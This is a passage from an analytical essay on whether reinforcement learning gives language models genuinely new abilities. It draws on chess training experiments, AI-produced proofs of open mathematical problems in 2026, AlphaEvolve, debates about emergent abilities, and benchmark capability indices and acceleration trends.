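where $N$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in new human games. The function $f$ turns that loss into an expected accuracy at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{ref}}$, which they set at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The function $g$ gives the gain for each tenfold increase. If $f$ is 40% and $g$ is 5 points, the model should score 35% with $10^{19}$ operations and 30% with $10^{18}$.

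Pretraining loss closely predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at small amounts of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at large ones. Shen and colleagues compared models that had learned from the same kind of games by the same method. Under those conditions, loss and coverage probably improve together, so the result need not contradict *The Coverage Principle*, in which average error could be a poor guide.

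Models that had seen more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of $T$. However, a steeper slope can mean either faster learning or a higher ceiling, because the gain per tenfold increase at the midpoint of the S-curve is about $0.58\,B\,(A - R_0)$. The straight-line fit can't separate the two. For the models with 20 million weights, the only size with enough data to fit the full S-curve, the ceiling rose as pretraining loss fell.

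For the 20-million-weight model, the best share of computing power to use for reinforcement learning grew from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Early reinforcement learning did little for a weak model, but further pretraining on human games helped less once the model was well pretrained.

That result was for single-attempt accuracy. Pass@16 rose sharply early in training for the smallest model tested, but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same amount of reinforcement learning did. The flat curve is quite strong evidence that the larger models mostly became more reliable, because Yue and colleagues' base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their trained versions, and here training added little even at 16.

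An average can stay flat while a lot changes underneath, so Shen and colleagues looked at single moves. They first checked whether training had simply exaggerated the existing preferences, raising every move's probability to the same power as power sampling does. It had done so on average, but the amount varied greatly between positions and the fit was only moderate. They then followed what happened to the correct move:

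- In some positions, it was already among the model's top three moves and became more likely. This was the main change on easy puzzles.
- In others, it rose from a probability below 5% into the top three. This became more common as puzzles got harder.
- In others again, it stayed outside the top three while the model grew more confident in a wrong move. This also became more common on harder puzzles.

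The improvements on rare moves and the growing confidence in wrong ones partly cancel out, so pass@16 can stay flat. Researchers would reach opposite conclusions about whether training had produced anything new, depending on whether they looked only at pass@16 or only at the rare moves that improved.

The rescued moves were not necessarily new to the model. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, so making a single such move more likely is ordinary sharpening. The change matters more in puzzles that need several of these moves, because the improvements multiply, as they did in Wang and colleagues' algebra problems. The 5% threshold also applies to the model after SFT. Some of these moves may have been more likely in the pretrained model, in which case reinforcement learning only restored them.

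The models' written reasoning also changed unevenly. They considered more and better moves at each point, and more often chose the best of them. But they didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

Shen and colleagues repeated the scaling part of the study in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight language model pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher accuracy after SFT and reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The researchers measured only single-attempt accuracy. Mathematics has no short list of legal moves whose probabilities they could track, so the evidence about rescued and wrongly reinforced moves comes only from chess.

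## Discoveries new to human knowledge as evidence

Shen and colleagues could follow every legal chess move through training because they had built the models themselves. Outsiders can't do this with the largest commercial models. They mostly see results, which in 2026 came to include proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades. No model can copy a proof that nobody has written, but the base model might still have found it given enough attempts. The laboratories behind these discoveries haven't published a test of whether it could.

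### Sixty-eight open problems

The most carefully controlled test uses questions posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought hardest and most interesting. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model made one attempt per conjecture without human help, and could use up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

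OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude solved none. The researchers also gave Astra extra attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the set-up. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures. These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

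| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 74, on colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548, on trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | 363 |
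| 571, on networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | 617 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI.

The Lean checks leave little doubt that Astra's five solutions are correct, but their originality is harder to judge. Conjecture 548, from 1962, is about trees, which are connected networks without loops. According to the conjecture, a network with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ links must contain every possible tree on $k$ points, provided $n$ is at least $k$. When $k = 4$, for example, any network with more links than points must contain every tree on four points.

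Astra's proof is short. It lists the points of the network in some order and marks a later point that has a link to the first one. If the network has $m$ links, there are exactly $2m(n-1)!$ ways to do this. The proof then shows that if some tree on $k$ points is missing from the network, there can be at most $(k-2)\,n!$ ways. Therefore

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{(k-2)n}{2}$$

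and a network with more links than that can't be missing the tree.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique that mathematics students learn. The hard part was finding what to count, which nobody had managed in more than sixty years. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may fall to a small change in existing methods, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. We would expect a proof like this if reinforcement learning had taught the model to combine familiar techniques. But the pretraining data surely included many counting arguments too, and nobody knows how often the pretrained model would have produced this one.

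The other models' failures don't settle the matter either. Each of the four tried conjecture 74 only once, and one failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve it. If each had a 50% chance of success, all four would fail only one time in sixteen, so Astra is probably much better at this problem. But it may differ from its predecessors in its pretraining data and size as well as its reinforcement learning.

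### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the speed can become infinite if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. This is one of the forms of solution that the official problem statement allows.

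OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

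People made many of the decisions in this project. OpenAI's researchers started it on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents (copies of the model that work with tools) to look for a proof that flows stay smooth, and others to look for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also had a separate program collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, received this kind of guidance and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

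The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. Yue and colleagues let their models write at most 16,384 tokens per answer, so 130 billion tokens is enough for nearly eight million of their longest attempts. With so much computation, a system may find a proof even if each agent's chance of finding a useful step is tiny. A fair test would have to give the model from before reinforcement learning the same number of tokens and the same guidance.

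OpenAI's model was still in training during the project, and the researchers switched the agents to a newer version partway through. At least two versions of the model therefore worked on the same problem. Comparing them could show something about the effect of training, but the researchers' account includes no comparison. They also mention only "training", without saying how much of it was reinforcement learning.

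The training data is also in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). OpenAI says that it used no specific user data to solve the problem and that its proofs differ significantly from the two mathematicians' proofs. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If such data did help, some of the credit would belong to the mathematicians' unpublished ideas.

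### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI's next release looks more like an experiment. In September the company said that the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems less than a month into its training, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

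Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would rule out most of the steering seen in the Navier–Stokes project, but it didn't publish the prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland considers such claims unverified until other people can use the model and reproduce the results.

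Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14. The independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release hasn't endorsed the results.

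Still, the number of problems attempted is useful to know. In August, OpenAI announced ten results that cost less than 2,000 dollars each, but Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. With 372 families from about 4,000 problems, the success rate might be around 9%, though a family needn't correspond to exactly one problem. This gives outsiders an idea of how often the trained model succeeds, but there is no such figure for the model before reinforcement learning.

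### Where a new result can come from

Sometimes an apparent discovery is already in the literature. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Bloom pointed out that the model had found published solutions. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) contrasts this with a real counterexample to another Erdős conjecture, which an OpenAI model found in May 2026 and Bloom helped to verify. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

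A proof that uses published ideas is no less valuable, but it may be weaker evidence that the model has an entirely new ability. In October OpenAI claimed to have settled the first half of another Millennium problem, by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted this on 10 November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem, but said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he's right, the model mainly contributed a huge amount of careful work along a known route. That ability is impressive,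 but it could come from making each step more reliable, as in Wang and colleagues' algebra problems.

New results can also come partly from the people who work with the model. Suppose biologists who have studied an enzyme for years describe their findings to a model, which then proposes how the enzyme works. The proposal could be right, and the model could have supplied an important step. But to use the proposal as evidence about the model, researchers would first have to separate what the model worked out from what the biologists told it.

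The same difficulty arises with the best-checked result of the autumn, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, published in November, is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Russian-language report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed on 21 November that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. A few additional checks were still running the next day, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet officially recognised the proof. In *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Alpöge says Claude helped him develop the proof and, in the last stages, moved faster than he did and proposed ideas that surprised him. This suggests that Claude contributed a lot, but a surprising suggestion made in conversation with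 an expert is weak evidence of how the model learned to make it.

Companies sometimes credit reinforcement learning directly. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's researcher Alexander Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and this model worked for hours. Wei's opinion carries some weight because he knows far more about the model than outsiders do. But he names two causes together, and the second lets the model search for longer.

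### Discovery with fixed weights, and with training on one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) shows that a system can find new results without training during the search. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program. The system keeps the good programs and puts some of them into later prompts so the model can improve on them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that could also serve as a building block for larger matrices needed 49.

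The weights of AlphaEvolve's Gemini models stayed the same throughout the search. AlphaEvolve uses something like a reward, but it stores what it learns from the scores in a growing collection of programs. So a new discovery doesn't show that training gave a model a new ability, even if the system reached it through thousands of scored attempts. AlphaEvolve also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because its Gemini models had already been through post-training and DeepMind didn't run the same search with versions that had only been pretrained.

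*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It applied reinforcement learning to gpt-oss-120b while the model worked on a single open problem. This openly released OpenAI model had already had both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The aim was to find one excellent solution, so the training favoured the best attempts over a good average.

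One of the problems was again from Erdős. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups, $A$ and $B$, so that the most common difference $a - b$ between a number in $A$ and a number in $B$ occurs as few times as possible. For large $n$, this minimum count is a fixed fraction of $n$, and a better split lowers the known upper limit on that fraction. The training run lowered the limit by about 0.01% from the previous record.

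The researchers also sampled the starting model 25,600 times without training it. The training run, which started from the same model and made the same number of attempts at the same problem, found better solutions. This comparison is much more informative than the record itself, because if training had merely given the model more chances to be lucky, repeated sampling should have done about as well.

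However, the comparison changes two things at once. During training, the model could start from its best earlier solutions, much as AlphaEvolve does, while in plain repeated sampling it started from scratch each time. On a task to write fast code for graphics cards, the researchers also tried removing only the training and only the reuse of solutions. The results got worse in both cases, so the training seems to have contributed.

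The experiment shows that, for a given number of attempts, changing the weights can lead to solutions that sampling alone misses. It's less clear that the model gained an ability. It practised on the one problem it had to solve, so a better solution doesn't show that it learned anything it could use elsewhere. The starting model's earlier reinforcement learning may also have been essential.

### What a laboratory would have to publish

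The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that the evidence for AI's mathematical abilities mostly doesn't come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his objections: companies announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance, and leave it unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. They add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. A company could fix all of these problems without showing what reinforcement learning contributed, because none of the fixes requires testing the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

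The most important result to publish is that of the same test on an earlier checkpoint, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. OpenAI's October evaluation would suit this well because it already had a fixed procedure for most results and a list of about 4,000 problems. Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per problem is not a large expense for OpenAI. If the earlier checkpoint solved nearly as many problems as the final model, most of the ability must have come from pretraining and SFT. The company would have to report every problem on the list, since comparing the models only on problems the final model solved would count its lucky successes as ability.

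A model that has only been pretrained would probably do terribly, possibly just because it doesn't know how to use the tools, keep notes for 16 hours or submit a proof in the required form. Laboratories should also test a copy that has learned these routines through rejection fine-tuning (RFT), using the same practice problems and number of rollouts as the reinforcement learning. They would also have to say whether unpublished drafts or conversations about the test problems had entered either model's training data.

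Even testing an earlier checkpoint would measure a gain better than it would show that the ability was new. Suppose OpenAI ran the checkpoint 100 times on conjecture 74, at up to $300 per attempt and $30,000 in total. If every attempt failed, the checkpoint's success rate would probably be below 3%, while Astra succeeded in all six of its attempts. Reinforcement learning would have made a huge practical difference, but a model that succeeds 3% of the time succeeds often enough for ordinary sharpening to raise its rate. Ruling out rates above 0.03% would take about 10,000 attempts and up to $3 million for this one conjecture. Testing the limits of a base model is therefore more expensive on famous open problems than on puzzles that take a few seconds per attempt.

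A laboratory could learn more for less money by starting the earlier checkpoint partway through the final model's successful reasoning. For the proof about trees, it could supply the reasoning up to and including the choice of what to count, measure how often the checkpoint completes the proof, and then repeat the test with slightly less of the reasoning. If the checkpoint usually completes the proof when given that choice but almost never makes the choice itself, then whatever later training added must mostly be the ability to make it.

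## Telling a new ability from faster progress on the same curve

A sudden jump in benchmark scores can come from how the benchmark is scored, and faster progress, even if it lasts, doesn't by itself show what the models gained. Many outsiders still look to these for signs of a new ability, because they can see scores and release dates but can't test the earlier checkpoints of commercial models.

### How steady improvement produces a jump

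The dispute about jumps began with pretraining. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small models' results. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better.

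Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules create most such jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches. Because the success rates on separate digits multiply, the score stays near zero long after the digits have begun to improve. The other gives credit only if a model ranks the right option of a multiple-choice question first. If the probability of the right option rises from 24% to 26% while that of the top-ranked wrong option falls from 26% to 24%, the score goes from no credit to full credit. When the researchers scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. Tests with more questions showed that even the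 small models did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, and later work partly supports both sides. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stay at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. But Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that jumps gradually disappear if all the models first practise the kind of task in the test. So some of the smaller models had been closer to the ability than their scores suggested.

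A model can also learn new procedures gradually. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments with an invented grammar, shortcuts that never appeared in the pretraining data became common over thousands of training iterations. The shape of a learning curve is therefore poor evidence of whether an ability is new.

The same progress can look like a new ability arriving within months when measured in percentages, which barely move near zero, but look steady on another scale. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30.2% on 24 July and 62.7% on 3 September. Converting each score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5, a rise of about 1.1 a month up to July and about 1.0 a month afterwards. Three scores can't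 establish a steady trend, but these can be explained without a sudden jump in ability.

Gaps between model releases can make steady progress look like a series of jumps. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. The best score was 161.7 in late April 2026 and 162.5 in early June, and no model beat that until GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. The average pace from April to September was about 14.5 points a year, almost exactly the trend of the previous two years, though an observer might have seen a plateau in August and a breakthrough in September.

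### What one number per model can show

The method behind Epoch's index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, since old benchmarks become too easy within a few years and nobody runs them on new models. They assume that a model $m$ scores on a benchmark $b$

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

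where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 1.5 should score 27%, and one with a capability of 2.5 should score 73%.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared differences between predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them, much as two chess players can be compared through opponents they have both met.

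The formula does not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch's public version rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The program receives no release dates or information about computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores rather than an assumption about progress.

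Suppose such a fit covers ten benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, and a model scores 50% on each, which gives it a capability of 2. Training then gives the model a new skill that raises its score on one benchmark to 95% and doesn't change the other nine. Its average rises to 54.5%, and the best-fitting capability is about 2.09. A second model that started from the same scores and gained 4.5 percentage points on every benchmark, by making slightly fewer mistakes, would also get 2.09, so the index doesn't distinguish a new skill from a small general improvement. At the average pace Ho and colleagues found for the best models, 0.55 units a year, either change would look like two months of ordinary progress.

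The evidence of a new ability may become even weaker as other models catch up. If all later models acquire the skill, researchers can fit their results by giving that benchmark a steeper slope. The new fit would then predict the originally surprising success for a model of that capability.

A new ability would show up as a score that a model's overall capability doesn't predict. Researchers could estimate that capability without using a chosen benchmark, predict the model's score on that benchmark, and then run the test. If models with similar overall capability usually score 5% and this one scores 60%, including on fresh questions, the estimate has failed to predict its successes. Researchers should compare results on individual questions where possible, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. To attribute the unexpected result to reinforcement learning, they would also have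 to repeat the test on the model from before that training.

Ho and colleagues did find a pattern in the prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers read this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things, which seems right. A model can be unusually good at programming because its developer gave it far more programming practice, even if it uses no procedure that its rivals lack.

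Using several numbers per model helps somewhat. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of the index with separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. A gain in agentic tasks alone would show up in the agentic score. But the scores come from existing benchmarks, so an ability unlike anything they test would still go unnoticed or raise one of the four scores.

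### The change of pace in 2024

A capability index can still show whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models, using a program to select the date where the first line ends and the second begins. That date was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, an increase of 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

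Such a change is hard to see while it is happening. Six months after the break, the old slope would have added 0.176 units and the new one 0.345. The difference of about 0.17 is roughly the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this difference is about 4 percentage points at the middle of the range, where scores are most sensitive.

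Uncertainty about each score makes a change in slope even harder to detect. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after it, a difference of 3.5 points over six months. The 90% intervals for the best models of spring 2026 extend about 3 points on either side. If four such models came out evenly spaced over half a year, with independent errors of that size, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 5 points a year, compared with the 7-point difference to be detected.

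Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with a known answer. They simulated models whose true capability rose steadily and then, in some runs, rose two, four or eight times as fast. Each model had scores on a quarter of the benchmarks, with random noise added. At moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if progress sped up across all models. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

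The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one history in five contained a real acceleration and the method never missed it, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post about the work, adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

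More data has since made the acceleration itself fairly convincing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each of four series and checked how well they predicted the later part. Curves that sped up did better than one straight line in three series: Epoch's index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Two separate lines described the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

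The fourth series, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at submitting working code for these problems and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI points out that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions, while the other three series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but WeirdML is only one exception, and its series includes just a year of results from before reasoning models.

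Even comparing the two lines can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies started using more of it at about the same time as they let models write far more before answering. That extra writing can raise scores by itself.

### Was the change too early for reinforcement learning?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after the break in the index. A LessWrong discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, raises the same timing problem for the task-length series. A fit to that series puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, and several models that don't reason before answering are already on it. Reinforcement learning from human preferences doesn't match the timing either, since OpenAI had used it in InstructGPT two years earlier.

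The early date is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that requires the two trend lines to meet can date a sudden improvement too early. A rough fit to Epoch AI's table puts the best non-reasoning models at about 132.5 points in September 2024, rising by 6 a year, and reasoning models at about 137.5, rising by 14 a year. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other about seven months earlier. Such a method could therefore show a sudden improvement in September as a change of slope in early 2024.

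A better reason for doubt is that the non-reasoning models sped up too. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch's 6 points a year therefore averages a slow period and a fast one. The starting point is uncertain, since the interval for the original GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, and some later models may have learned from the answers of reasoning models. Still, the data give little support to the idea that training for long reasoning produced the whole acceleration. Developers mostly haven't disclosed how much reinforcement learning their non-reasoning models of 2024 received.

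The task-length series comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though in March METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

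Faster and slower trends diverge sooner in time horizons than in index scores. Starting from one hour, a seven-month doubling time gives about 1.8 hours after six months, and a four-month doubling time gives 2.8. But researchers disagree about when the pace changed. The LessWrong fit dates the change to early 2024, before the first reasoning model, while Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after that model appeared.

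The agreement between METR's series and Epoch's index is also less reassuring than it seems, because many of the same models and kinds of task appear in both. Ho and colleagues found that a model's index score predicts the logarithm of its horizon fairly well. By their conversion, the two slopes of the index correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's figures. If companies began to train harder on checkable software tasks in 2024, both measures would have sped up, whatever happened to abilities that neither tests.

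METR's series has also reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. In May 2026 METR said that the tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least 16 hours". A model that succeeds on nearly all the long tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. So the series that seemed best suited to detecting another acceleration has been of little use for that since the spring.

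### A later break, in the design of experiments

The clearest break after 2024 appears in a much narrower test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem such as finding the best selection of pretraining text for a small model. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. The models and 24 human experts could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor per task.

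The main measure is how much computing time a model saves compared with the best human attempt. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Among the leading models, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). A test that did not assume a date for the break placed it at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated series without a break showed a break as strong. Over six months, the old pace would have raised the multiplier by about a third, while the new pace quadrupled it.

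The break also appears when the researchers plot the multiplier against Epoch's index instead of time. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. The newer models are much better at choosing experiments than the earlier trend would have predicted from their overall scores. This is the closest the trend evidence comes to showing a success that general capability doesn't predict.

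But the scores models reached by the end of a run, regardless of how quickly, show no significant break in the trend. The leading models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the best model tested, the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14 times the expert's, while the compute multiplier rose about eightfold.

Part of the difference may be another case of steady progress looking like a jump, because the multiplier measures quality in hours and improvements usually get harder to find as a run goes on. If an expert reaches 95% of their final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%, then a model that ends at 95% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends level with the expert has a multiplier of 1. A gain of about 5% in the result doubles the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the break still appears after many changes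 to their method, including in 82% of resampled data sets when they left out the two newest models, but those checks don't remove this effect.

They also had a language model sort 540 final submissions from the models into four classes: tuned versions of known recipes, new combinations of published parts, combinations with at least one substantially modified part, and inventions with a part that existed nowhere in the literature. Combinations and modifications became more common as the multiplier rose. There were no inventions among the submissions or among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts produced none either, so the tasks may give little scope for invention in 40 hours. Even so, the sharpest acceleration reported in 2026 occurred among models that were recombining known parts, as the models did in most of the composition experiments.

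### One S-curve after another

Some researchers expected progress to have slowed by now. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a levelling curve about as well as exponential growth. They treated reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the abilities of the model underneath. For a reasoning model released at date $d$, the horizon is

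$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

where $b$ describes the underlying models, $r$ describes reasoning, and each follows an S-curve. Without reasoning, the term in $r$ drops out. Their fit put the midpoint for the underlying models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then fell below it.

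The idea is reasonable. The researchers prove that multiplying several S-curves, spaced out in time, can produce roughly exponential growth until the last one flattens, so a long exponential record doesn't guarantee that growth will continue. If reasoning is the last curve, growth should soon end. Similar thinking applies to a single reinforcement learning run, where accuracy levels off as computing power grows.

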